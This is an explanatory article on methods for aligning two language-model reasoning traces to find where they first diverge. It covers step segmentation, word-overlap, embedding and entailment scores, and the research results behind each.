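# Aligning two reasoning traces step by step to find where they first diverge

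## What it means for two reasoning traces to diverge

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before or with its answer to a problem. Two traces for the same problem may reach different answers, or the same answer by different routes, and anyone who wants to know why has to find where they first diverge. A reader can do this by eye for two short traces, but reasoning models often write thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem, and a researcher may have ten traces for each of several hundred problems. A procedure for finding the divergence splits both traces into steps, matches the steps of one against the steps of the other, and reads from the start until the match fails. This matching is called alignment, a term from sequence comparison that is unrelated to aligning a model with human values.

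The idea of finding where two traces first diverge predates reasoning models. *TraceDiff* (2017) describes a tool for students learning to program that compares the execution of a student's incorrect program with that of a fixed version and highlights the first step at which their values differ. This works for programs because a variable's values in the two runs can be compared directly. Reasoning traces are harder to compare because they are mostly prose, and the same calculation can be worded differently, appear in a different place, or be part of a longer sentence. *Probing Reasoning Flaws and Safety Hierarchies with Chain-of-Thought Difference Amplification* describes a technique with a similar name, but it steers a model's outputs by amplifying the difference between two contrasting reasoning paths, whereas trace alignment compares existing texts.

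### Pens and notebooks

A customer buys 12 pens at 3 dollars each and 5 notebooks at 4 dollars each, and gets 10% off the total. Suppose a model writes these two traces for the problem.

| Trace A | Trace B |
|---|---|
| A1: The pens cost 36. | B1: Notebooks: 5 × 4 = 20. |
| A2: The notebooks cost 20. | B2: Pens: 12 × 3 = 36, so together 56. |
| A3: The total is 56. | B3: A 10% discount leaves 56 − 10 = 46. |
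| A4: 10% off leaves 50.40. | |

A text diff, which compares two files line by line, reports a difference at step 1 and at every later step, because the traces have no line in common. Yet both traces calculate 36 for the pens, 20 for the notebooks and 56 together. Their inferences first differ at A4 and B3, where one trace subtracts ten per cent and the other subtracts ten dollars.

*R2R* (Fu, Ge and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a difference in text is also a difference in reasoning. The study took responses by a model with 32 billion parameters and checked, at each token, what a model with 1.5 billion parameters would have written next after the same beginning. The small model's choice differed at 10.8% of 7.6 million tokens. For each difference, the large model finished the sentence from both choices, and a third model judged whether the two sentences differed in meaning, logic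 or conclusion. They did at only 4.9% of all tokens, so more than half of the textual differences were neutral, like "let us" in place of "let's". The judgement covers one sentence at a time, so a word whose effect shows up only later would count as neutral too. Even so, a procedure that stops at the first textual difference will usually stop too early.

### The task, stated exactly

The first trace is a sequence of steps a₁, …, aₘ and the second is b₁, …, bₙ, where a step is the unit of comparison. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (Sun, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses this form, parsing a model's response into a final answer and a sequence of steps, each of which is a sequence of sentences. *FinChain* (2025), a benchmark of financial reasoning, attaches an intermediate result to every step, which is the value that the step computes. In the example, A1 has the result 36, while B2 has two results,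 36 and 56. Whether B2 should be one step or two depends entirely on the rule for dividing a trace into steps.

A step alignment maps steps of one trace to the corresponding steps of the other. In the example, it links A1 and A3 to B2, A2 to B1, and A4 to B3. A1 and A3 share a partner, and the links from A1 and A2 cross. A step without a partner is a gap.

Two steps can correspond without agreeing. A4 and B3 correspond because both apply the discount, but they produce different results. An alignment that linked only steps with equal content would leave both unmatched, and the reader would see two unexplained gaps instead of one disagreement.

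*Scaling Speculative Decoding with Lookahead Reasoning* (2025), a paper about speeding up generation by having a small model draft text for a larger one to check, gives a usable definition of agreement. Its prompt tells a language model to call two steps aligned if they "convey essentially the same meaning and generate same calculation results", and unaligned if this is too hard to determine. The requirement about results separates A4 from B3, which are worded similarly. Treating doubtful cases as unaligned will produce some false divergences, where the traces are reported to diverge but make the same inference. Treating them as aligned would instead produce missed divergences, where the inferences differ but the steps are judged equal.

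The task is to find the first divergence between the two traces, which is either the earliest pair of corresponding steps whose inferences differ or the earliest gap that holds an inference the other trace lacks, whichever comes first. If there is neither, the answer is "none". A gap doesn't count if the other trace still contains the inference. For example, if B2 ended at "12 × 3 = 36", A3 would lose its explicit counterpart, but B3 would still contain the total of 56, so trace B would lack no inference. Because the traces may order their steps differently, finding the earliest divergence also requires choosing which trace's order to follow. If one trace serves as a reference, it makes sense to follow that one. Otherwise the choice is arbitrary, and it can change the result when the traces are heavily reordered.

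Conventions for locating the divergence also differ by one step. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), a study of agents that operate websites, defines the "bifurcation point" as the last state that two runs share before they diverge. By that definition, the bifurcation point in the example is the total of 56, one step before A4 and B3.

A first error is a property of a single trace. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of mathematical solutions in which experts marked the earliest mistake, defines it as the index of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. It counts steps from 0, so trace B would get the label 2 and trace A the label −1. It stops at the earliest error because the correctness of later steps becomes debatable, since they can apply valid rules to a wrong value. The first divergence has the same advantage over later ones, which may only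 result from it. If the pens problem went on to split the bill between two people, the traces would continue with 25.20 and 23. Both halvings would be correct, and the values would differ only because of the earlier discount step.

In the pens-and-notebooks example, the first divergence is also trace B's first error, but this might not hold if the example were slightly different. A third trace could discount the pens to 32.40 and the notebooks to 18 before adding them to get 50.40. It would diverge from trace A at once but contain no mistake. Two traces that both take off ten dollars would share a first error and never diverge. A correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct steps either. Among solutions with correct final answers, Zheng and colleagues' annotators found a wrong step in 3.5% of those for GSM8K's grade-school problems and 51.8% of those for Omni-MATH's olympiad-level problems.

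A visible trace need not reflect the computation behind the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) defines cases in which a model appears committed to an answer at least two steps before its trace states it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) has a category for models that silently ignore an altered step and continue with correct reasoning. A first divergence is therefore the point where two texts first differ, which may not be where the underlying computations first differ. Sun and colleagues likewise limit their claims to the text.

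### Cut, compare, align, decide

The procedure has four parts. *Cutting* turns each text into a list of steps. *Comparing* gives each candidate pair of steps a score or verdict on how well they match. *Aligning* uses those scores to pair steps and leave gaps. *Deciding* applies a rule, often a threshold on the score, to find the first place where the traces no longer make the same inference. A mistake in an early part carries through to the output. If the cutting rule joined B1 and B2 into one step, the method could still find the discount, but a comparison designed for a single result per step would have trouble with a step that contains three numbers.

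Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026) use all four parts in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, although their steps are mostly actions. They studied a deployed system that answers questions about product documentation by searching for pages and then writing a reply, and ran each of 739 questions ten times, giving 45 pairs of runs per question. A judge model (a language model prompted to assess whether answers are equivalent) first excluded the pairs with equivalent answers, leaving 8,092. The researchers divided the runs into steps using the system's own logs, then compared steps by measuring the word overlap between search queries and between blocks of reasoning. When a step had several queries, they matched these across the two runs and used the least similar matched pair. They then used fixed thresholds to identify the first step at which the runs acted differently.

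Differences in searching came first in 43.9% of the divergent pairs, and in 20.1% the cause was only the number of parallel searches in the first round. For one question, one run opened with four searches and another with three. The researchers note that these shares may depend on the thresholds they used, and they did not try others. Their filter also limits the figures to divergences that ended in different answers, so two runs that searched differently but reached the same answer are not among the 8,092.

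### Kinds of pair

What a first divergence tells a reader depends on where the two traces come from.

Some comparisons treat one trace as a correct reference and place the divergence where the candidate trace departs from it. *FinChain* compares a predicted solution with a gold solution, both step by step and in the final answer. *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens* (2025) measures the semantic consistency between a candidate chain and a reference chain that humans prefer, which is a weaker standard than correctness. In either case, a departure is a mistake only if the problem has no other sound route, and other routes are easy to find, as in the trace that discounted the pens first.

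When one of a model's traces reaches the right answer and another reaches a wrong one, the point where they diverge may be where the failure began. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* compares successful and failing runs of the same web task and finds that, for most agents, the first step onto a losing branch is opening the wrong item page. A prompt in *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* (2026) asks a model to find the earliest decision point at which successful and failed agents diverged, then explain what the failed agent did wrong there. This treats the first difference as the mistake, but that difference may have been harmless and the real mistake may have come some steps later.

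Researchers can also compare correct and incorrect traces in bulk, without aligning any pair. *AbductionBench* (2026) averages judged features of correct and incorrect traces by relative position in the trace, and finds more unresolved contradictions in the incorrect ones from the first steps. These averages show where problems tend to begin, but they cannot locate the step at which a given trace diverged from another.

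When the same model runs twice on the same prompt, a divergence is mostly due to chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and defined the first divergence of two runs as the first position where their tokens differ. Runs often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens, and the small differences grew into different solution strategies. Setting the temperature to 0, which in theory makes a model always choose its most probable token, did not make the runs deterministic.

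A change of hardware alone can make two traces diverge. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports that, with the same prompt on different graphics processors, the first differing token came after a mean of 65 to 208 tokens in traces thousands of tokens long. Using 32-bit numbers instead of the 16-bit BF16 format made the first difference come much later, in one case after a mean of 3,551 tokens. Traces from different models or differently worded prompts are also subject to this variation, so a divergence between them means little until someone has checked how early and how often reruns of the same model and prompt diverge.

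When the traces come from two models, a divergence shows what one model does that the other would not. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) measured how much a small base model's predictions disagreed with a larger reasoning model's at each token of the small model's output. The sharpest disagreements clustered about 5% of the way into the response. Planning words made up 1.89% of all tokens but 14.13% of the 1% with the most disagreement. When the larger model took over at about 8% of tokens, the small model recovered most of the larger model's reasoning performance, which is good evidence that these early disagreements matter. Shen and colleagues, like Fu and colleagues, compare two models after identical preceding text, so they need no alignment. Once each model has written its own trace, the preceding text is no longer the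 same, and the steps of the two traces have to be matched.

**Two wordings or languages of one question.** Sun and colleagues collected traces from six models in seven languages and kept the pairs in which both answers were correct. They scored how well the steps of each trace matched steps in the other on a scale from 0 to 1, and the averages were between 0.50 and 0.63. They read a low score as "divergence, not failure", since two correct traces can legitimately differ. Bilingual annotators noted differences in content, step size and order more than in wording, with the content differences being missing material. The traces often first diverged at the setup step in science problems and in the middle in yes/no commonsense questions.

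As a control, the researchers paraphrased questions in English. For 272 of 337 questions, the two English traces agreed more closely with each other than the original English trace did, on average, with its counterparts in other languages, so changing the language has an effect beyond changing the wording. The researchers did not rerun the identical prompt, so it is unclear how much of the difference between the two English traces is due to the paraphrase.

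Two traces can diverge over whether to help with a request, so that one ends in refusal and the other in compliance. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) split traces into sentences, gave the model successively longer beginnings of each trace, and had it continue each beginning ten times to see when the outcome stopped varying. For each of two models, they sampled 32 requests for which different traces led to different outcomes. In a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained on the larger model's outputs), the first sentence often determined the outcome. In GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open-weight model, the outcome took shape more gradually.

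Some opening sentences that led the distilled model to opposite outcomes were very similar in meaning. A method that matches steps by meaning could treat such a pair as matching and report the divergence only at a later step, where the refusal becomes explicit.

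## Cutting each trace into steps

A trace is a single string of text, and researchers have no agreed definition of where one step ends and the next begins. The simplest rules choose a mark in the text, called a delimiter, and cut wherever it occurs. *TRACES* (Belkhiter, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2026), which describes a way to stop a model soon after it finds the answer, states this formally. The trace is a sequence of tokens y₁, …, yₙ. If the boundaries fall at positions r₀ = 1, r₁, r₂ and so on up to the last token, step i runs from rᵢ₋₁ to rᵢ. Different delimiters divide the same text into different steps, and because the procedure reports the first divergence as a step, they can also change its result.

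### Headers and blank lines

A prompt can make step boundaries clear by telling the model to begin each step with "Step 1:", "Step 2:" and so on. A program then cuts the text wherever it finds that pattern. The model's numbering determines the steps, so one header may cover a single multiplication and the next a whole derivation. The method fails when a model writes no headers. Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, reproduced a study in which Zhao cut traces at such headers and, where there were none, at double line breaks or sentence ends. Such a fallback is risky when comparing two traces, because if only one has headers, the program would cut them by different rules.

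Splitting at blank lines is the most common method, according to Belkhiter and colleagues. It works on any text, needs no model and always gives the same output for the same input. But models also put blank lines in the middle of a thought. In *STEPWISER*, which trains models to judge reasoning step by step, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) show a trace in which the words "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" are one step and the equation they introduce is the next. This leaves the first step with nothing to compare and separates the equation from its explanation. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *Reasoning Jury* that blank lines can also appear inside code, multi-line algebra and lists of cases. If a model uses single line breaks instead, the rule may not split the trace at all.

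Cochran's reproduction may show how much data can be lost to that second problem. Cochran cut traces by four models at blank lines, had each model continue from the end of every step, and measured how much the resulting answers varied. This requires at least two steps that yield a readable answer, so Cochran excluded problems with fewer. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, this excluded 14.0% of the 1,319 problems in the GSM8K test set, while none of the other three models lost more than 1.7% on either of the two benchmarks. The models were prompted to put each step "on its own line", which they can do with single line breaks, and cutting at blank lines misses those. That would explain the loss, but so would continuations without a readable answer, and the exclusion figure doesn't separate the two causes.

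The rule tends to cut the long traces of reasoning models too finely. Xiong and colleagues found that it splits traces from most open-source reasoning models into more than 150 steps of only about 30 tokens each.

Some researchers add conditions to the rule. Wang and colleagues cut at a blank line only if the text before it ends in a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, so an equation introduced by a colon stays with its introduction. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which maps how the parts of a trace depend on each other, requires a full stop before the blank line and a capital letter after it. These conditions remove some steps that are too small but create others that are too large, because an equation without a closing full stop gets joined to the next paragraph. Wang and colleagues support their version with arguments rather than error counts.

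### Sentence ends and transition words

The steps in the pens-and-notebooks table are sentences. A program that splits a trace into sentences can't cut at every full stop, because that would break A4 in the middle of 50.40. A bigger problem is that a sentence can hold two inferences, as B2 does, or none. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) cut traces into sentences for a tool that helps readers find errors, and needed a language model to pick out the sentences with a checkable claim. A sentence like "Let us consider this approach" makes no checkable claim, and when two traces are aligned it often has no partner, even if the reasoning is the same.

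Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, compared paragraphs with sentences as steps. They sorted the paragraphs of reasoning traces into seventeen types of reasoning behaviour, then repeated the analysis on 100 randomly chosen traces using sentences instead. This gave about 1.63 times as many steps, but the main patterns stayed "broadly consistent". They also found that 82.2% of paragraphs fitted exactly one type.

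These results offer only limited reassurance for trace alignment, because a paragraph with three calculations can fit a single type and still contain three places where another trace might differ. The patterns are also averages over many traces, so they can stay the same even if an event moves within one trace.

Another option is to cut at words that signal a change of direction. Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, use a program that looks for "so", "wait", "however", "therefore", "let me verify" and similar phrases. It then merges any step shorter than 100 characters with the next one, because a short passage of the form "first … so …" is often a single argument. When this method fails, it is typically because the model moved to something new without using a listed phrase, which makes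 the step too long. Trace A contains none of these phrases, so it would stay in one piece. Trace B contains only the "so" in the middle of B2, and the merging would undo that cut because the whole trace is under 100 characters.

Real traces are longer and have more of these words. Banfi and colleagues checked the program on 545 traces in which a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 answered graduate-level science questions from GPQA. The program found an average of 62.1 steps per trace, which the researchers compared with a segmentation by the language model GPT-5 Mini. Of the program's steps, 91.5% matched, 8.4% combined text that GPT-5 Mini had separated, and fewer than 0.1% split text that it had kept together. The errors were concentrated in some traces, with more than a tenth of the steps wrong in 13.3% of them.

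GPT-5 Mini wasn't an independent reference, though, because the researchers had also used it to extract keywords for the list of phrases. The comparison includes no boundaries marked by humans. The list is also specific to one model, which makes the method awkward for comparing traces from two models, because a list that suits one may leave the other's trace in large pieces.

Banfi and colleagues had first tried to find step boundaries using sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent a sentence's meaning. They tried several ways of grouping neighbouring sentences with similar embeddings, but none gave stable boundaries. The groups often depended more on sentence length and recurring connecting words than on the reasoning.

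### Letting a model place the boundaries

A language model can divide a trace into steps based on the purpose of each passage. The researcher gives the model the trace and a definition of a step, and it returns the same text with the boundaries marked.

Xiong and colleagues give one of the more precise definitions of a step, which they call a chunk. Each chunk serves a single purpose, such as setting up an equation, completing a self-contained calculation or stating a conclusion. Its lines must form one continuous line of reasoning, so a new chunk begins as soon as the focus shifts. A new chunk must also begin when the solution moves to another phase, such as from solving for a variable to verifying the answer, or to an explanatory aside. The model must put tags around each chunk without changing any words or line breaks.

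Models don't reliably follow that last instruction. When Lee and colleagues asked models to segment whole traces, the segments often didn't match the original text, and some were over 10,000 characters long. Wang and colleagues add that the boundaries change when the same model segments the same trace again, so the reported point of divergence could move between runs even though neither trace has changed. Lee and colleagues reduced the mismatches and overlong segments by cutting traces into paragraphs with a fixed rule and asking the model only to divide the paragraphs further.

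They also compared a model's step boundaries with human ones. In their scheme, a step is a sentence, or part of a sentence if its clauses do different jobs, as in "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check." One of the researchers segmented 31 traces by hand, about 2,100 steps in all. In 95.6% of the mismatches between these steps and the model's, one side had kept a sentence whole and the other had divided it. Few other kinds of mismatch were possible, since no step could be longer than a sentence. The model made the finer cut in 64.2% of these cases. These percentages don't show how common mismatches were. Some mismatches may also be matters of taste, since only one person set the human boundaries.

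Lee and colleagues judged from examples that these mismatches had little effect on the overall structure of a trace. Their judgment is more useful for studying how an argument fits together than for identifying a step by number, because each extra cut raises the number of every later step by one.

Xiong and colleagues also trained models to mark chunks as they write. They sampled 16 solutions to each of 20,000 math problems, kept up to four correct ones per problem, and had a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, segment each solution eight times. They discarded any segmentation that didn't reproduce the original text exactly, then fine-tuned two small Qwen models on the rest. The average solution went from 9.6 blank-line steps to 6.0 chunks for the model with 1.5 billion parameters, and from 9.9 to 6.8 for the one with 7 billion. Accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark hardly changed.

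The evidence that chunks are better units is indirect. Xiong and colleagues trained some judges on blank-line steps and others on chunks, then tested how well they found the first error in ProcessBench solutions. With reinforcement learning, the smaller judge's average score was 36.1 with chunks and 32.4 with blank lines under one labelling scheme, and 36.2 and 31.0 under another. With ordinary supervised training, the choice made almost no difference. So chunks can be easier to learn from, but these results don't show that the chunk boundaries are in the right places.

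The researchers didn't test the method on models that write long reasoning traces, where they expect it to help most. A model trained this way also marks only the text it writes itself, so existing traces and traces from models the user can't train still need a separate segmenter.

### How step size breaks the matching

If one trace has larger steps than the other, a method that pairs steps one to one will leave some steps unmatched. For example, B2 corresponds to both A1 and A3. If the method pairs B2 with A1, A3 becomes a gap. A reader who took the first gap as the divergence would place the divergence at the total, where the traces agree. Allowing several steps to match one avoids this mistake.

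Large steps can also hide a difference. One of Xiong and colleagues' examples asks for the sum of the digits of a two-digit number that divides both 5,644 and 5,865. The number is 17, but the trace factors 5,644 as 2² × 7 × 11², which is actually 3,388, and settles on 11. The chunked version puts this factorisation in the same step as a correct statement about the size of the number and the search for common divisors. A correct trace would probably have a step with the same purpose, similar wording and many of the same numbers, so a comparison of the two whole steps could easily rate them as equal. Cutting at blank lines puts the factorisations in a separate step, where the wrong factors make up much more of the text.

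Very small steps cause the opposite problem. If a segmenter splits "x should be 17, but I should double-check" after the comma, the second half becomes a separate step that a trace without the check would lack. Such steps can also mislead a model that looks for errors. In Lee and colleagues' scheme, steps that only plan or comment can't be wrong. Yet they report that 24–51% of the errors flagged by the models they tested, which were trained to score individual steps, were in steps of this kind.

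Smaller steps also make the matching take more computation. The 931 traces that Chen, Wu and colleagues collected for problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, had 177,687 paragraphs, or about 191 each. Two traces of that length have about 36,000 possible pairs of paragraphs. If cutting at sentences gave 1.63 times as many steps in each trace, there would be about 97,000 possible pairs.

### The same mistake under different numbers

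Even if the matching works perfectly, the reported step number depends on how the traces are cut into steps. The table shows which step would contain trace B's discount mistake under each rule, assuming each example trace is a single paragraph.

| Rule | Steps in A | Steps in B | Step of B with the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank lines | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Transition words, without merging | 1 | 2 | 2 |
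| One purpose per chunk | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Sentence ends | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| One claim per step | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The chunk row assumes that the segmenter separates the full price from the discount. The last row splits B2 into the price of the pens and the total, which moves the mistake from B3 to B4 even though the text of the trace is the same. If one study reports a divergence at step 3 and another reports one at step 4, they may have found the same divergence, so step numbers from different segmentations can't be compared. Benchmarks such as ProcessBench avoid this problem by fixing the steps in advance.

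Giving the position as a share of the trace helps only a little. In the trace with the wrong factorisation, the first error is in the fifth of twelve blank-line steps (42% of the way through) and the second of four chunks (50%).

Step size can affect other results too. Zhao and Cochran both measured the share of traces in which uncertainty about the answer never rises noticeably from one step to the next. For the same model on the full GSM8K test set, Zhao's figure was 68.1% and Cochran's was 56.3%. Cochran notes that dividing traces into a different number of steps would have this kind of effect. More steps mean more chances for a rise. But the two studies also differed in temperature and several other settings, so the gap can't be attributed to segmentation alone.

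### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to report a text offset (a position in the original text) instead of a step number. In trace B, the sentence about the discount begins at character 59 under every segmentation rule. The offset should refer to the claim that differs, because the start of the step containing it still depends on the rule. In this example, that step starts at character 1 when the trace is split at blank lines, 43 when it is split at transition words and 59 when it is split into sentences.

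Offsets are easy to record when a program cuts the text, since it can store the positions as it goes. They are harder to recover when a model has returned an altered copy. Lee and colleagues recover them by searching for the placement of the segments on the original text that matches the most characters in the same order. An offset locates a point in only one trace, so a first divergence needs two offsets, one in each trace.

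Using the same segmenter, settings and fallback for both traces removes differences caused by the tool, but the steps may still differ in size because the models write differently. Cochran applied the same blank-line rule to four models on GSM8K. The median number of points where uncertainty could be measured, roughly one per step, ranged from 3 for Mistral to 8 for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The range might have been wider if Cochran hadn't limited each trace to eight steps.

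Splitting every step into single claims makes it easier to spot a wrong clause in an otherwise correct step. In the example, both traces get separate steps for the pens, the notebooks, the total and the discount. But finding the claims usually takes a language model, which may alter the text, and having more steps makes matching slower. A claim can also lose its context. When "so together 56" is read on its own, it's unclear what adds up to 56. A model could rewrite it as "the pens and notebooks together cost 56", but the step would then no longer be a quotation from the trace, so its offset would be harder to find.

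A researcher who can't settle on one rule can run the procedure under two segmentations and report both results, much as Chen, Wu and colleagues did for their averages. If both runs place the divergence at the same claim, the result doesn't depend on which of the two rules was used. Otherwise, the divergence is known only to within the stretch of text between the two claims. This at least doubles the work, and each run may need its own similarity threshold, since one chosen for sentences may not suit paragraphs. Checking only a random sample of traces, as Chen, Wu and colleagues did with 100, takes less work, but it only estimates how often the reported point moves and doesn't show which of the unchecked traces are affected.

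## Deciding whether two steps say the same thing

After cutting both traces into steps, the procedure scores each candidate pair. Two pairs from the pens-and-notebooks example can test any such score. A2 ("The notebooks cost 20") and B1 ("Notebooks: 5 × 4 = 20") make the same inference in different words, so they should score high. A4 ("10% off leaves 50.40") and B3 ("A 10% discount leaves 56 − 10 = 46") resemble each other but reach different results, so they should score low. Scores based on wording tend to rate pairs like A2–B1 too low, which causes false divergences, while scores based on general meaning tend to rate pairs like A4–B3 too high, which causes missed divergences.

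### Exact text and shared words

The strictest comparison scores a pair of steps 1 if every token is the same and 0 otherwise. A related measure is the position of the first differing token, the smallest k for which aₖ ≠ bₖ. All four example steps begin with different words, so both pairs score 0 and first differ at k = 1. These measures work best when two traces begin identically, as reruns of one prompt often do.

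Word overlap is more forgiving. If W(a) is the set of words in step a, the Jaccard score is

J(a, b) = |W(a) ∩ W(b)| / |W(a) ∪ W(b)|,

the number of shared words divided by the number of distinct words in the two steps together. Ignoring capitals, punctuation and arithmetic signs, A2 and B1 share "notebooks" and "20" out of six words, which gives 0.33. A4 and B3 share "10%" and "leaves" out of nine, which gives 0.22. ROUGE-L, a score developed for evaluating summaries, also considers word order. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has L words, the balanced form of the score is 2L / (|a| + |b|), where |a| and |b| are the lengths of the steps in words. The results are 0.50 for A2–B1 and 0.36 for A4–B3.

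Both scores rank the pairs correctly, but by a narrow margin, and small changes in wording would reverse the ranking. If A2 were "Five of those at four dollars is twenty", it would share no words with B1 and score 0. If B3 were "10% off leaves 46", it and A4 would share three of their five distinct words, giving a Jaccard score of 0.60.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found the same pattern while auditing automatic checks that some AI agents use to decide whether a rewritten text has kept its meaning. Edits that reversed an instruction had a Jaccard score of about 0.72 with the original, while complete rewrites that kept its meaning scored about 0.06. Reversing an instruction usually takes one added or replaced word, whereas rephrasing it replaces most of the words. The sample was small and mostly short software or clinical instructions, so the exact scores may not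 apply to reasoning traces. The same problem probably occurs there, though, because a wrong number is also a one-word change.

Results from *FinChain* suggest how much paraphrase lowers lexical scores for reasoning. Of the models tested on the full benchmark, GPT-4.1 had the best average final-answer score (84.66 out of 100), but its solutions scored only 30.12 on ROUGE-L against the reference solutions. GPT-5-mini scored lower on final answers (80.28) but higher on ROUGE-L (39.74). Much of the missing overlap must come from differences in wording, detail or method rather than wrong results.

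### Sentence embeddings

An encoder turns each step into a sentence embedding. If step a has the vector u and step b has the vector v, their cosine similarity is

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

Cosine similarity is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Encoders give related words similar vectors, so "off" and "discount" raise the similarity of steps A4 and B3. A word-overlap score would count these words as a difference.

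An early set of embedding scores for reasoning steps was *ROSCOE*, by Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2023). Its basic score compares a step hᵢ with every sentence rⱼ of another text, such as the problem or a reference solution, and keeps the closest match:

(1 + maxⱼ cos(hᵢ, rⱼ)) / 2.

Taking the maximum lets A2 match B1 even though their positions differ. But a step gets a high score whenever anything in the other text resembles it. The closest match for A4 in trace B is probably B3, so the step where the traces disagree could still score well. *ROSCOE* includes other measures for detecting contradictions.

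The exact cosine for each example pair depends on the encoder, but both would probably be high because the steps in each pair share a topic, which strongly influences these scores. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes part of the problem to researchers defining semantic similarity mainly by topic, which leaves out information such as negation. Seven of the eight kinds of task in MTEB, a common benchmark for embeddings, use embedding similarity. An encoder could therefore do well on many tasks without clearly separating a price of 46 from one of 50.40.

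### Changed numbers and negations

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 embedding models on 1,000 questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each question came with two candidate answers that differed only in the number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. A model was correct if the question's embedding was closer to that of the answer that met the condition. Accuracy averaged 54% across 18 ways of writing the numbers, against 50% for guessing. It was highest, at 62%, for short decimals such as 0.8, and no better than guessing for four-digit integers.

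This test is harder than comparing two steps, because the model has to represent which number is larger. An embedding might separate 46 from 50.40 without representing that only one of them is above 48. A second experiment by Deng and colleagues is closer to comparing steps. They used one model to encode 1,000 versions of a sentence about a shareholder, changing only the size of the holding from 1 to 1,000, and compared each version with the next. The similarities were almost all close to 1, and higher than when the model encoded the numbers alone. The embedding seems to depend mostly on the surrounding words. Neighbouring whole numbers are a hard case, but many arithmetic errors are just as small.

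Negation causes similar problems. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares a long sentence about research grants with edited versions of it. Adding "very well", which hardly changes the meaning, gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negation gave 0.98. This is only one example, but Frias's audit found the same problem in a system in use.

That system had a check meant to raise an alarm when the cosine between an instruction and its rewrite fell below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and it raised no alarms because their cosines were all between 0.832 and 0.9997. One rewrite changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.9608. Fifteen faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, so changing the cutoff wouldn't have separated the two groups.

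Frias also reported how well the scores ranked faithful rewrites above changed ones, using AUROC, which here is the chance that a random faithful rewrite has a higher cosine than a random changed one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 0 is a completely reversed ranking. For negations, AUROC was 0.433 in one set of texts and 0.442 in another. For changed quantities or units, it was 0.160 and 0.067, so the text with the wrong quantity or unit usually had a higher cosine with the original than the faithful rewrite did. This suggests that cosine is a poor way to compare arithmetic steps, where wrong quantities are a common mistake.

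However, embeddings contain some information about these changes. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared about as many words with the original, the two best encoders separated them with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90. In 29 of 36 comparisons at matched overlap, the reversal changed the embedding more than the paraphrase did. The cosine scores in the audit therefore failed largely because they depended more on wording than on meaning. Each condition had only ten pairs, so the ranking of individual encoders is uncertain. The encoder in the audited system performed close to chance even at matched overlap.

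*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that some changes in meaning are harder to detect than negation. It made small changes to English sentences and tested whether embedding models still placed a translation of the original closer to the original than to the changed version. Models did best when the change was a negation, and worse when it swapped who did what to whom or replaced a word with its opposite or a more general one. A model that passes a test on the word "not" may therefore still miss "increase" in place of "decrease", or a subtraction with the numbers in the wrong order.

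Longer texts made the changes harder to detect. In one dataset, average accuracy was 15.4% lower for paragraphs with only one changed sentence than for single sentences, and in another it was 16.0% lower. These tests compare texts across languages, so the results also depend on how well a model handles translation, but they support the earlier concern that large steps can hide a difference.

Fine-tuning can help with negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) trained encoders on examples of negation and hedging generated by a language model. The encoders improved on negation benchmarks and did about as well as before on general ones. Training on text from the right field doesn't necessarily help with numbers, though. Deng and colleagues found that an embedding model fine-tuned on financial data had no clear advantage over the original model on their financial questions.

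### Entailment in both directions

A natural language inference (NLI) model compares two texts more directly. It reads a premise and a hypothesis and estimates the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. Two steps mean the same thing if each entails the other, so a simple score is

E(a, b) = min(P(a entails b), P(b entails a)).

B1 entails A2, because 5 × 4 = 20 includes the price of the notebooks. A2 alone doesn't entail B1, since it contains neither the 5 notebooks nor the 4 dollars. Adding the question to the premise supplies both numbers, so the pair should then pass the two-way test. A4 and B3 contradict each other if they discount the same total, but A4 doesn't include the total, so the model also needs the earlier steps. Without this context, a strict two-way test would report false divergences whenever one trace is terser than the other.

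The direction of entailment can show that one trace has combined two steps of the other. For example, B2 entails both A1 and A3, but neither of them entails B2.

Michail and colleagues used two-way entailment to confirm that their changed sentences differed in meaning from the originals. They rejected a pair if the model predicted entailment in both directions, or if the probability of entailment was above 0.8 in either. They inspected 200 of the remaining pairs from each of three datasets and judged at least 99% to be valid. The filter let through few pairs with the same meaning, but this was an easy test because the researchers had designed every edit to change the meaning. The inspection also doesn't show how many real changes the filter rejected.

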